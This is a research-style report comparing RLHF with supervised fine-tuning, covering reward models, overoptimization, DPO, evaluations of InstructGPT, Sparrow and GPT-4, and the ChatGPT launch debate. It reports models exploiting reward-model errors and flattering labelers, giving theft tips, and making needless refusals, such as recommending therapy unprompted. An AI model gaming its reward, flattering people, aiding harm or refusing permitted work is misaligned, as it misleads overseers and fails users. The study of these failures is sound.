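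The reinforcement learning stage penalizes the model's own bad replies, whereas pretraining and supervised fine-tuning only raise the probability of text that somebody else wrote. Stiennon and colleagues note that imitation does not distinguish between an important error, like a made-up fact, and an unimportant one, like choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. In RLHF, a made-up fact can lower a reply's score by several points and a different synonym can leave it unchanged, provided labelers notice the difference.

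Labelers' knowledge limits how well RLHF can reduce falsehoods. A labeler who doesn't know a person's birthday can't reward the right date, and may well prefer a confident wrong answer to "I don't know".

RLHF affects the other problems less directly. It makes high-scoring replies more probable, so random sampling matters less, but some randomness remains. Sensitivity to wording should decrease for requests like those in the training prompts, but it may not for unusual requests, where the reward model may also be unreliable. InstructGPT's training also scored only one reply to each prompt, without continuing the conversation, so the model was not penalized for a reply that would cause problems ten turns later.

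A rise in average reward during RLHF shows that a chatbot's replies have improved by the reward model's standard. Developers cannot use it to determine how often the chatbot will fail, because no reward score separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

### How a model exploits its reward model

Everything so far assumes that the reward model scores replies correctly. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labelers' choices about 72 percent of the time, and 70 percent for labelers whose rankings were not in its training data. This accuracy is respectable, since labelers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, but it still means the model was often wrong.

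In the example of the three replies, suppose the insult is sarcastic and the reward model wrongly scores it as a friendly answer worth 2 points. The same formula then raises its probability from 2 percent to 4.9 percent. Training makes high-scoring replies more common whether or not they deserve their scores, and stronger optimization amplifies the effect of scoring errors. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

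Christiano and colleagues saw the problem in the video game Pong. In one test, they replaced the human judges with software that used the game's true score, and collected all of its comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, so the game-playing program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the program's behavior changed helped prevent this.

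Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained summarizers too hard against an early reward model. Labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Their later reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

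Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall. Asking people to judge thousands of replies at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled comparisons for smaller reward models, and language models then trained on the smaller ones. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the gold score closely followed

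$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is 2.7 times as far. In terms of the KL divergence itself, a model that goes about seven times past the best point will have lost everything it gained, if the formula holds that far.

Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

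How much further can more labeling take a model? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the maker allows. They prove this for a simplified model of the problem and find a close fit in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The logarithm makes for steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the limit by only about 41 percent. It also means that a maker with few comparisons should stop early, because moving further from the starting model will mostly exploit errors.

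Errors can also come from the human feedback itself. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed factors that make the outcome hard to predict. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. If so, the reward model learned the labelers' preference correctly, but the preference was the problem. Sycophancy can arise the same way if labelers like replies that agree with them.

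### What companies use in 2025 and 2026

Companies still train on human preferences, but PPO with a separate reward model is now one option among several. In its summary of a textbook on RLHF, the publisher Manning describes a mixture of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler way to train on comparisons, known as DPO. It starts from the formula for the best model and solves it for the reward, a step that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out:

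$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The three replies illustrate this. Training multiplied the helpful reply's probability by 2.55 and the evasive reply's by 0.345. The logarithms of those factors are 0.94 and −1.06, and the difference is 2, exactly the gap between their rewards. A language model's own probabilities can therefore serve as its reward model. DPO puts them into the reward model's loss and trains the language model directly on labelers' comparisons:

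$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO takes much less engineering than PPO. In its basic form, however, it learns from a fixed set of replies, so it doesn't score the new replies the model writes during training. DPO is also subject to Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls for DPO and similar methods too, along the same curve that Gao and colleagues found. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

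Developers can also replace the labelers with a language model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for this. The model reads a conversation and two possible replies, then answers only A or B to indicate which reply better fits a stated principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". These judgments are cheap enough to collect by the million, but any systematic errors the judging model makes carry over into the reward.

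For some tasks, a program can score the output without human or AI judgment. It can compare the answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code against tests. This leaves no reward model whose errors the chatbot could learn to exploit, although code can pass a poor set of tests without doing what the user wanted. Most of the failures that worried companies in 2020 can't be tested this way. No program can check for certain that a reply to someone in distress is kind and safe, so that part of a chatbot's training still depends on human or AI judgment.

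All of these methods require somebody to decide what a good reply is. For InstructGPT, OpenAI defined this in its instructions to about 40 labelers. OpenAI now publishes the Model Spec, a much broader description of how it wants its models to behave. The spec sets limits that no instruction can override, and an order of priority for when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. A model follows such a document only as far as it has been trained to, so labelers, judging models or tests still have to turn the rules into rewards.

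## Controlled comparisons: what RLHF changed, and what supervised training would have done

In 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all published comparisons of models with and without RLHF. Most of these compare the finished model with a base model that has been given, at most, a good prompt, so they measure the combined effect of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. Fewer compare the finished model with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which we need in order to tell whether the reinforcement learning was necessary.

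### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. In 85 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which has the same size and design. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

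GPT-3 without a prompt is a weak baseline because it often doesn't answer at all. For a fairer test, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the better text in front of every request, GPT-3 lost to the trained model 71 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent without it. Under the formula that links reward scores to labelers' choices, an 85 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points and a 71 percent win rate to a gap of 0.90. By this rough measure, two hours of work on a prompt closed almost half the gap between GPT-3 and the trained model.

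The test might have favored InstructGPT in two other ways. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, and the labelers who judged the replies had also supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues got about the same results when they used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and when they used labelers who had supplied no training data.

Labelers also answered specific questions about each reply. On tasks that call for using only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It was also better at obeying explicit limits, such as a length of two paragraphs, and labelers judged its replies more suitable for a customer assistant. Businesses would pay for these improvements, but few could send out summaries unchecked if one in five contained made-up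 information.

The labelers also looked for sexual and violent content, harmful advice and encouragement of self-harm. Such replies were so rare on customers' prompts that the differences between models were not statistically significant. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether RLHF made these failures rarer in ordinary use, though they were among the ones that most worried companies.

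### Where InstructGPT was no better, or worse

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues used 5,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, with many more toxic ones than usual. The paper's summary reports that InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be polite and respectful. But its average toxicity score over all 5,000 prompts was only 16 percent lower, at 0.196 compared with 0.233. Without the instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When they were told to use language as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285.

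Social bias did not fall either. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic who has finished a repair. An unbiased model should give both the same probability. InstructGPT's probabilities were about as uneven as GPT-3's, and more uneven when it was told to be respectful. The measure is crude because it counts any firm preference as bias, even one that doesn't match a stereotype.

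InstructGPT's labelers had put helpfulness first during training, which probably explains much of this. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of tips. GPT-3's response was safer only because it failed to answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

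### Rewarding harmlessness as well

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic trained to be both helpful and harmless. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked it for help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In others, they tried to provoke it into being abusive or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

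Models trained only on helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which were still very helpful. The two goals conflict so strongly that a reward model trained on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A company that rewards only helpfulness may therefore be training its chatbot to assist with harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's next paper on the subject, starts with a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness and then trains it to be harmless.

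Rewarding harmlessness led to a different problem. Many of the early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well for harmlessness. Because crowdworkers had picked the worse reply at each turn, the data also contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

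The training also improved larger models' scores on standard language tests and on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but it lowered small models' scores on the language tests. The models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but bias between groups remained. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

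Anthropic's procedure did not include supervised training on demonstrations. The assistant started from a model trained to act as if a set of helpful conversations always preceded the user's message, a method Bai and colleagues compare to simple prompting. The experiment shows that RLHF can work without demonstrations, but it did not test whether training on demonstrations alone would have worked.

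### Sparrow and its rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good behavior into 23 rules for DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each participant received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. DeepMind trained one reward model on these conversations and other reward models on people's preferences between replies, then used both kinds of score in reinforcement learning. When participants tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations.

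Specific rules make a failure rate easier to measure. In a test on conversations with an untrained version, people agreed more about whether it had broken any specific rule (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.37). But a list of rules covers only the failures that somebody thought of. When participants were free to look for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

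The training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. To protect participants' well-being, they had collected less data on these rules. Sparrow could also search the web, where it often found convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes. Some of the people who judged preferences had never worked with the rules, and may have chosen replies that broke them.

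Reinforcement learning also made some stereotyping worse. On a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test of gender bias and from 0.05 to 0.10 on a test with questions too ambiguous to answer. Much of the second increase seems to have come from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. Each stereotyped answer may look acceptable alone, so a rule applied to single replies can't detect the pattern.

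Glaese and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for human preference alone. People much preferred these versions' replies to the untrained model's, but these versions broke more rules. This matches the results for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's helpfulness-only models. RLHF can make a chatbot safer or more dangerous, depending on what the reward measures.

### GPT-4 before and after

Most of the impressive safety figures in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) don't measure the effect of RLHF. GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, and it produced toxic text on 0.73 percent of RealToxicityPrompts, compared with GPT-3.5's 6.48 percent. But GPT-3.5 was an earlier, weaker model that had also been trained on human feedback, so the gap combines the effects of better pretraining, more safety data and everything else OpenAI had changed.

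Three comparisons in the report involve GPT-4 before and after this later training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0, so RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's knowledge. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 improved a great deal after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions. The third comparison shows that the later training made GPT-4's calibration worse.

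A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it rates as 70 percent likely are correct. Calibration could help a company deal with unpredictable errors, because software could withhold low-probability answers or send them to a person. The base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a broad multiple-choice exam, but the finished version was much less so. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that calibration also deteriorated between the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B.

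Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of miscalibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured calibration after each stage of training and found that supervised training on instructions made it significantly worse, while RLHF afterward had little further effect. But *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that Anthropic's RLHF models appeared very miscalibrated, although they had no ordinary supervised stage. Perhaps whichever kind of training comes first causes most of the miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to both, and argues that calibration will continue to suffer as long as developers optimize for accuracy and don't measure calibration.

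Some of the lost information is recoverable. In Anthropic's experiment, raising the temperature to 2.5, which turns a 99 percent probability between two options into about 86 percent, largely fixed the problem on several tests. This suggests that the training mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without changing which answers it was more confident about. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that several commercial models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words, though the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

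OpenAI says that after RLHF, its models could still be "brittle" on unsafe requests and too cautious on safe ones. Early GPT-4 outputs included an overview of how to build a bomb and a refusal to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI blames such errors partly on incomplete instructions to labelers. It added a GPT-4 classifier that sorted replies into categories such as proper refusal, evasive refusal and forbidden content, and adjusted the reward accordingly. It also added more supervised examples. It still recommended monitoring for abuse, because users could get around the training.

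### Taking the reinforcement learning out of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a supervised version of GPT-3 trained on the labelers' demonstrations. Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a good prompt somewhat more, the supervised model more still, and the models trained with PPO most. The finished InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73 percent of the time. Its win rate against prompted GPT-3 was about the same, even though prompted GPT-3 ranked below the supervised model, so the win rates don't fully match the ranking. Still, labelers clearly preferred the model's outputs much more after the last stage of training.

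On other measures, the stages had quite different effects. This table covers the 175-billion-parameter models. InstructGPT is the version with pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning, and "PPO" is the version without it.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
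| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| TruthfulQA, true | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Evenness between "he" and "she" (1 is best) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

The supervised model was the least toxic, or nearly the least toxic, under all three instructions. Human raters also found it the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least and rated them the worst fit for the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it was writing very short or broken text. Compared with the supervised model, reinforcement learning did not clearly reduce toxicity, and it made the model far more toxic when instructed to be, so obedience to offensive instructions seems to have come from the reinforcement learning stage.

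Reinforcement learning appeared to do better than supervised training on truthfulness when an automatic judge scored the answers. By its scores, the supervised model gave many more true answers than GPT-3, but about half of them were uninformative, whereas nearly all the PPO models' true answers were informative. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judge overstated the PPO models' gains. Human judges found small but significant improvements over GPT-3.

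The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised model went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the model PPO started from went through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The extra repetition may have made the supervised model's output narrower and less even. The difference probably had little effect on the preference results, because the repetition raised labelers' ratings of the supervised model, and PPO's results hardly depended on the starting model.

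A bigger problem is that the PPO models benefited from much more human judgment. The supervised model's roughly 13,000 prompts came mostly from labelers. The reward model had about 33,000, mostly from customers, who also wrote the test prompts. Some of the 73 percent may therefore reflect more feedback, on more relevant prompts, rather than the algorithm. For a fairer test, researchers could give the supervised model the same feedback by training it to imitate the replies that labelers ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues mention this kind of method as one to explore.

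*SuperHF* (2023) compared RLHF with supervised training on Meta's LLaMA. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the preferred reply from each of 49,516 pairs, without reinforcement learning. When they then applied RLHF, the model's average score from a reward model on new prompts rose only marginally. A supervised method that repeatedly used the reward model's scores did about as well as RLHF. In this test, most of the available gain came from imitating good replies, though people might have noticed differences that the scores did not reflect.

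Sparrow's results also suggest that feedback matters more than the way a developer uses it. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both produced models that broke fewer rules than the prompted model when people tried to make them do so. DeepMind could also generate eight replies and send the one that the reward models scored highest, much as Google did with LaMDA. With this selection, people judged answers with cited evidence to be plausible and supported 76 percent of the time for the supervised model and 78 percent for the reinforcement learning model, a difference within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning combined with selection still gave the best overall results for preference and rule-keeping. Generating eight replies also costs more each time a customer sends a message, while the cost of reinforcement learning comes mostly during training.

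### text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and LIMA

OpenAI sold supervised models under the InstructGPT name well after the first one. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) lists how OpenAI trained each model in the series. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME ("feedback made easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model replies that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It used PPO and a reward model only for text-davinci-003.

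OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which uses human feedback without reinforcement learning, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* credits the newer model's method with aligning it better to human instructions. But Scale sells human labeling and had supplied labelers for InstructGPT, so it had an interest in the success of RLHF. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, and that even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. Any improvement in text-davinci-003 could therefore come from its data. The two models are better evidence of what OpenAI considered fit to sell, which for a long time included models without RLHF.

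*LIMA* (2023) makes the boldest case for supervised training. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 prompts. They generally preferred LIMA's replies to text-davinci-003's, and often judged them as good as GPT-4's or better. The paper concludes that a model gains nearly all of its ability in pretraining, and that a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out.

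LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from base models with different pretraining, so LIMA's advantage could have come from LLaMA. The paper's comparison with Alpaca 65B is better controlled because Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model. It was trained on 52,000 examples and also did worse than LIMA. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters more than their number, but LIMA and Alpaca 65B were both supervised, so the comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning.

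The test also measured typical quality, whereas early chatbots were risky to release because of rare failures. Each model wrote only one reply to each prompt. Even if all 300 of LIMA's replies had been harmless, the true rate of harmful replies could still have been about 1 percent. A company could have used LIMA's method to build a chatbot that people liked, but it would have needed much more testing to learn how often the chatbot would produce embarrassing replies.

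These comparisons suggest that good supervised training could have produced a useful assistant by 2022, though people would probably have liked it somewhat less than one trained with RLHF. The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when researchers can easily collect many judgments of a model's own replies but can get few good demonstrations. That was roughly OpenAI's situation, since ranking several replies takes much less effort than writing an excellent one.

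### Inputs unlike the training examples

A maker can't train a chatbot on everything the public will type, so it matters how well good behavior carries over to new inputs. InstructGPT's training prompts were over 96 percent English, but it could often follow instructions in other languages. It wrote a story in French about a time-traveling frog, which GPT-3 had failed to do. Asked for a similar story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. It also tended to accept false premises, which were rare in its training prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues presented these as examples. They did not count how often such things happened or report whether the supervised model did the same.

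Chu and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training and reinforcement learning more directly, using a card game that requires arithmetic and a navigation task. According to the summary in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), supervised models tended to memorize the training data and struggled with new variations, while reinforcement learning produced reasoning that carried over better. *Reasoning Before Translation* also found reinforcement learning consistently better for translating legal texts, and it cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning beat supervised training by 8 percentage points on unfamiliar questions.

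In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task that tests what a model can tell about itself, then measured its performance on a wider set of such tasks. Performance improved under all three recipes that used only reinforcement learning and fell under all three that included supervised training, even when reinforcement learning followed. The recipes ranked in the same order on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

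Other researchers found that supervised training often generalized poorly because of how people did it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the apparent memorization to training examples that all use the same prompt. With varied prompts and examples that include worked reasoning, ordinary supervised training generalized well. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually learns from many more attempts at each problem. In its experiments, supervised training could generalize better than reinforcement learning when given a carefully mixed dataset and the same number of attempts.

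These results are strong evidence that supervised training can do more than memorize. They also show that simple comparisons often favor reinforcement learning because it lets a model see a wide range of its own attempts, while a supervised dataset is often small and uniform. Developers in 2021 had not worked out these refinements, so their supervised models probably generalized less well than supervised models can now.

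Most of this newer research is about a different kind of reinforcement learning from the one that produced InstructGPT. The card game and the medical questions have correct answers that a program can check, whereas RLHF relies on a reward model that may be wrong, especially on unusual inputs. So even if reliable rewards teach a model general arithmetic skills, labelers' rankings won't necessarily teach it to be tactful in new situations.

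### How much the output narrows

Both methods make some replies more likely and others less likely. Bai and colleagues write that language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning typically produce a much narrower range of outputs. Their own models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to complete a sentence like "The CEO was a" with a word that reveals the person's gender.

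People have sometimes blamed RLHF for a lack of variety in outputs that it did not cause. In 2022, a writer on the forum LessWrong described how text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same responses, and attributed this to RLHF. After OpenAI published its training methods, *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the claim, because text-davinci-002 was a supervised model. The writer admitted to having treated an attractive hypothesis as fact.

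Supervised training is now a well-documented cause of narrowing in the range of a model's outputs. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed the effect across several models and tests. They attribute it to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add that the narrowing hampers later reinforcement learning, because a model that always tries the same approach has little to learn from. When they changed the supervised stage to preserve variety, math test scores after reinforcement learning rose by an average of 1 to 2 points.

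*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related series of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised training, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The Think models lost most of their output variety in the supervised stage, while the Instruct models lost most of theirs during DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO removed less from the Think models because they had little variety left. Reinforcement learning then restored some variety to the Think models on most tasks. But it reduced the Instruct models' variety on a set of grade-school math problems by 37 percent of the base model's level. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning typically kept 94 percent of their variety.

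*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about math models, finding that supervised training encouraged variety in token choice and reinforcement learning restricted it. It compared three public models from different developers, so differences in their data may explain the result. How much a model's output narrows seems to depend at least as much on the data and the order of the training stages as on the training method.

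Narrower output makes a chatbot easier to test, because a tester can learn from a few tries what most customers will see. But as with a low temperature, the usual reply may be bad, and the tester may still miss rare bad replies.

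## What the launches of ChatGPT, Bing and Character.AI show

Product launches provide some evidence of which chatbots would have sold, which controlled comparisons can't show. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Character.AI, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each released a chatbot that would talk about almost anything. These launches don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chatbots also differed in base model, price, personality and purpose, and it is still unclear how Microsoft and Character.AI trained theirs.

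### ChatGPT and its nearest relatives

In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its paid service for developers. For the next ten months, anyone could pay to use a model that followed instructions, but few people outside the software industry noticed. OpenAI had trained these models with supervised fine-tuning. It began selling text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF, only days before it opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30.

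ChatGPT was free and ran in a web browser. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster in 20 years. They based this on web traffic, which averaged about 13 million visitors a day that month, more than twice December's level. By February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating…*

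The recent figures are weak evidence about RLHF. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since 2022 and added a great deal to the product, and its competitors train on human preferences too. ChatGPT's first two months are more informative, but the chatbot was free then, so its growth shows only that people wanted to use it.

In the same week as ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was built on the same GPT-3.5 family of base models and trained with the same method, RLHF. It remained a tool for developers, so RLHF alone was not enough to create a mass market. ChatGPT also had training for conversation and a free web page, and this comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

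Meta's BlenderBot 3 was also free to try but attracted no rush of users, so a free web page was not enough to draw them. It had a weaker base model than ChatGPT and different training, and either could explain why people were less interested.

### Habryka and Christiano

In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped invent RLHF, defended his work on it against critics in AI safety. They argued that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitation worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then others would have adopted it anyway.

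Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, wrote that he was very confused by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone would have the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. He argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling them, including keeping them from saying controversial things. Getting the same control from supervised training would have taken much more work, because somebody would have had to produce suitable examples.

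Christiano disputed how much reinforcement learning from human feedback had contributed. OpenAI's models had become considerably more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and he thought earlier chatbots had struggled mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. He considered the improvement from text-davinci-002, a supervised model, to text-davinci-003 real but modest. He thought it mattered much more that ChatGPT was trained to talk directly with users and was so easy to try. People had also failed to notice how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so ChatGPT surprised them and went viral. He believed that a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He expected that without ChatGPT the public would have noticed the improvement eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

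The disagreement over the $10 billion figure turned out to be mostly a misunderstanding. Habryka meant total investment in AI, including large companies' internal spending, and he put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. After Habryka explained this, Christiano said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised the total by 2 to 5 percent. They still disagreed about how much of that increase to attribute to RLHF.

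Part of that disagreement arises because Habryka compared ChatGPT with GPT-3, a base model, while Christiano compared it with a chatbot trained on good examples. It is quite possible that human feedback of some kind was essential and that reinforcement learning was an optional way to use it. The controlled comparisons of InstructGPT fit this view fairly well, though the supervised model had learned from less feedback.

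Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only difference. Others in the discussion pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared a base model newer than GPT-3's, and that ChatGPT seemed to keep more of a conversation in its context. One person who used OpenAI's models most days had seen the big jump in quality between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, before any reinforcement learning. Another was unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, where a judge tries to tell the model from a person, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. These are individual impressions, and the second person admitted that better prompts might have helped text-davinci-002.

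They also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have used RLHF. Habryka said that no other company focused on making models more capable had set up its own RLHF training, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had trained Sparrow with RLHF by then, but Habryka could reasonably have excluded that case too, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman was also motivated by safety.

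One commenter guessed that the two methods produce good replies about equally often, but that RLHF is better at preventing bad ones. Fear of bad replies strongly influences whether a company releases a chatbot, so if the guess is right, RLHF could matter a lot commercially even if it hardly raised average quality. The guess could reconcile the two positions, but the evidence for it is mixed. Reinforcement learning did not clearly make InstructGPT less toxic than its supervised version, but Anthropic's reward for harmlessness made its models harder to provoke into bad replies.

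Christiano and Habryka both had a stake in how much RLHF mattered commercially. If its effect was minor, Christiano's research had done little to speed up AI development, but if it was crucial, Habryka had been right in warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercialization.

Christiano added a footnote long afterward, partly because people had interpreted the essay so differently. He wrote that he still thought RLHF was great, but people overestimate its practical effect on how systems behave "relative to the counterfactual training techniques". He also guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period.

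### How ChatGPT's builders explained it

Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, told an interviewer that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He said the difference was that ChatGPT was better aligned with what people wanted to do with it, talked in dialogue, was easy to access and tried to be helpful. Schulman added that it was quicker to infer what users meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

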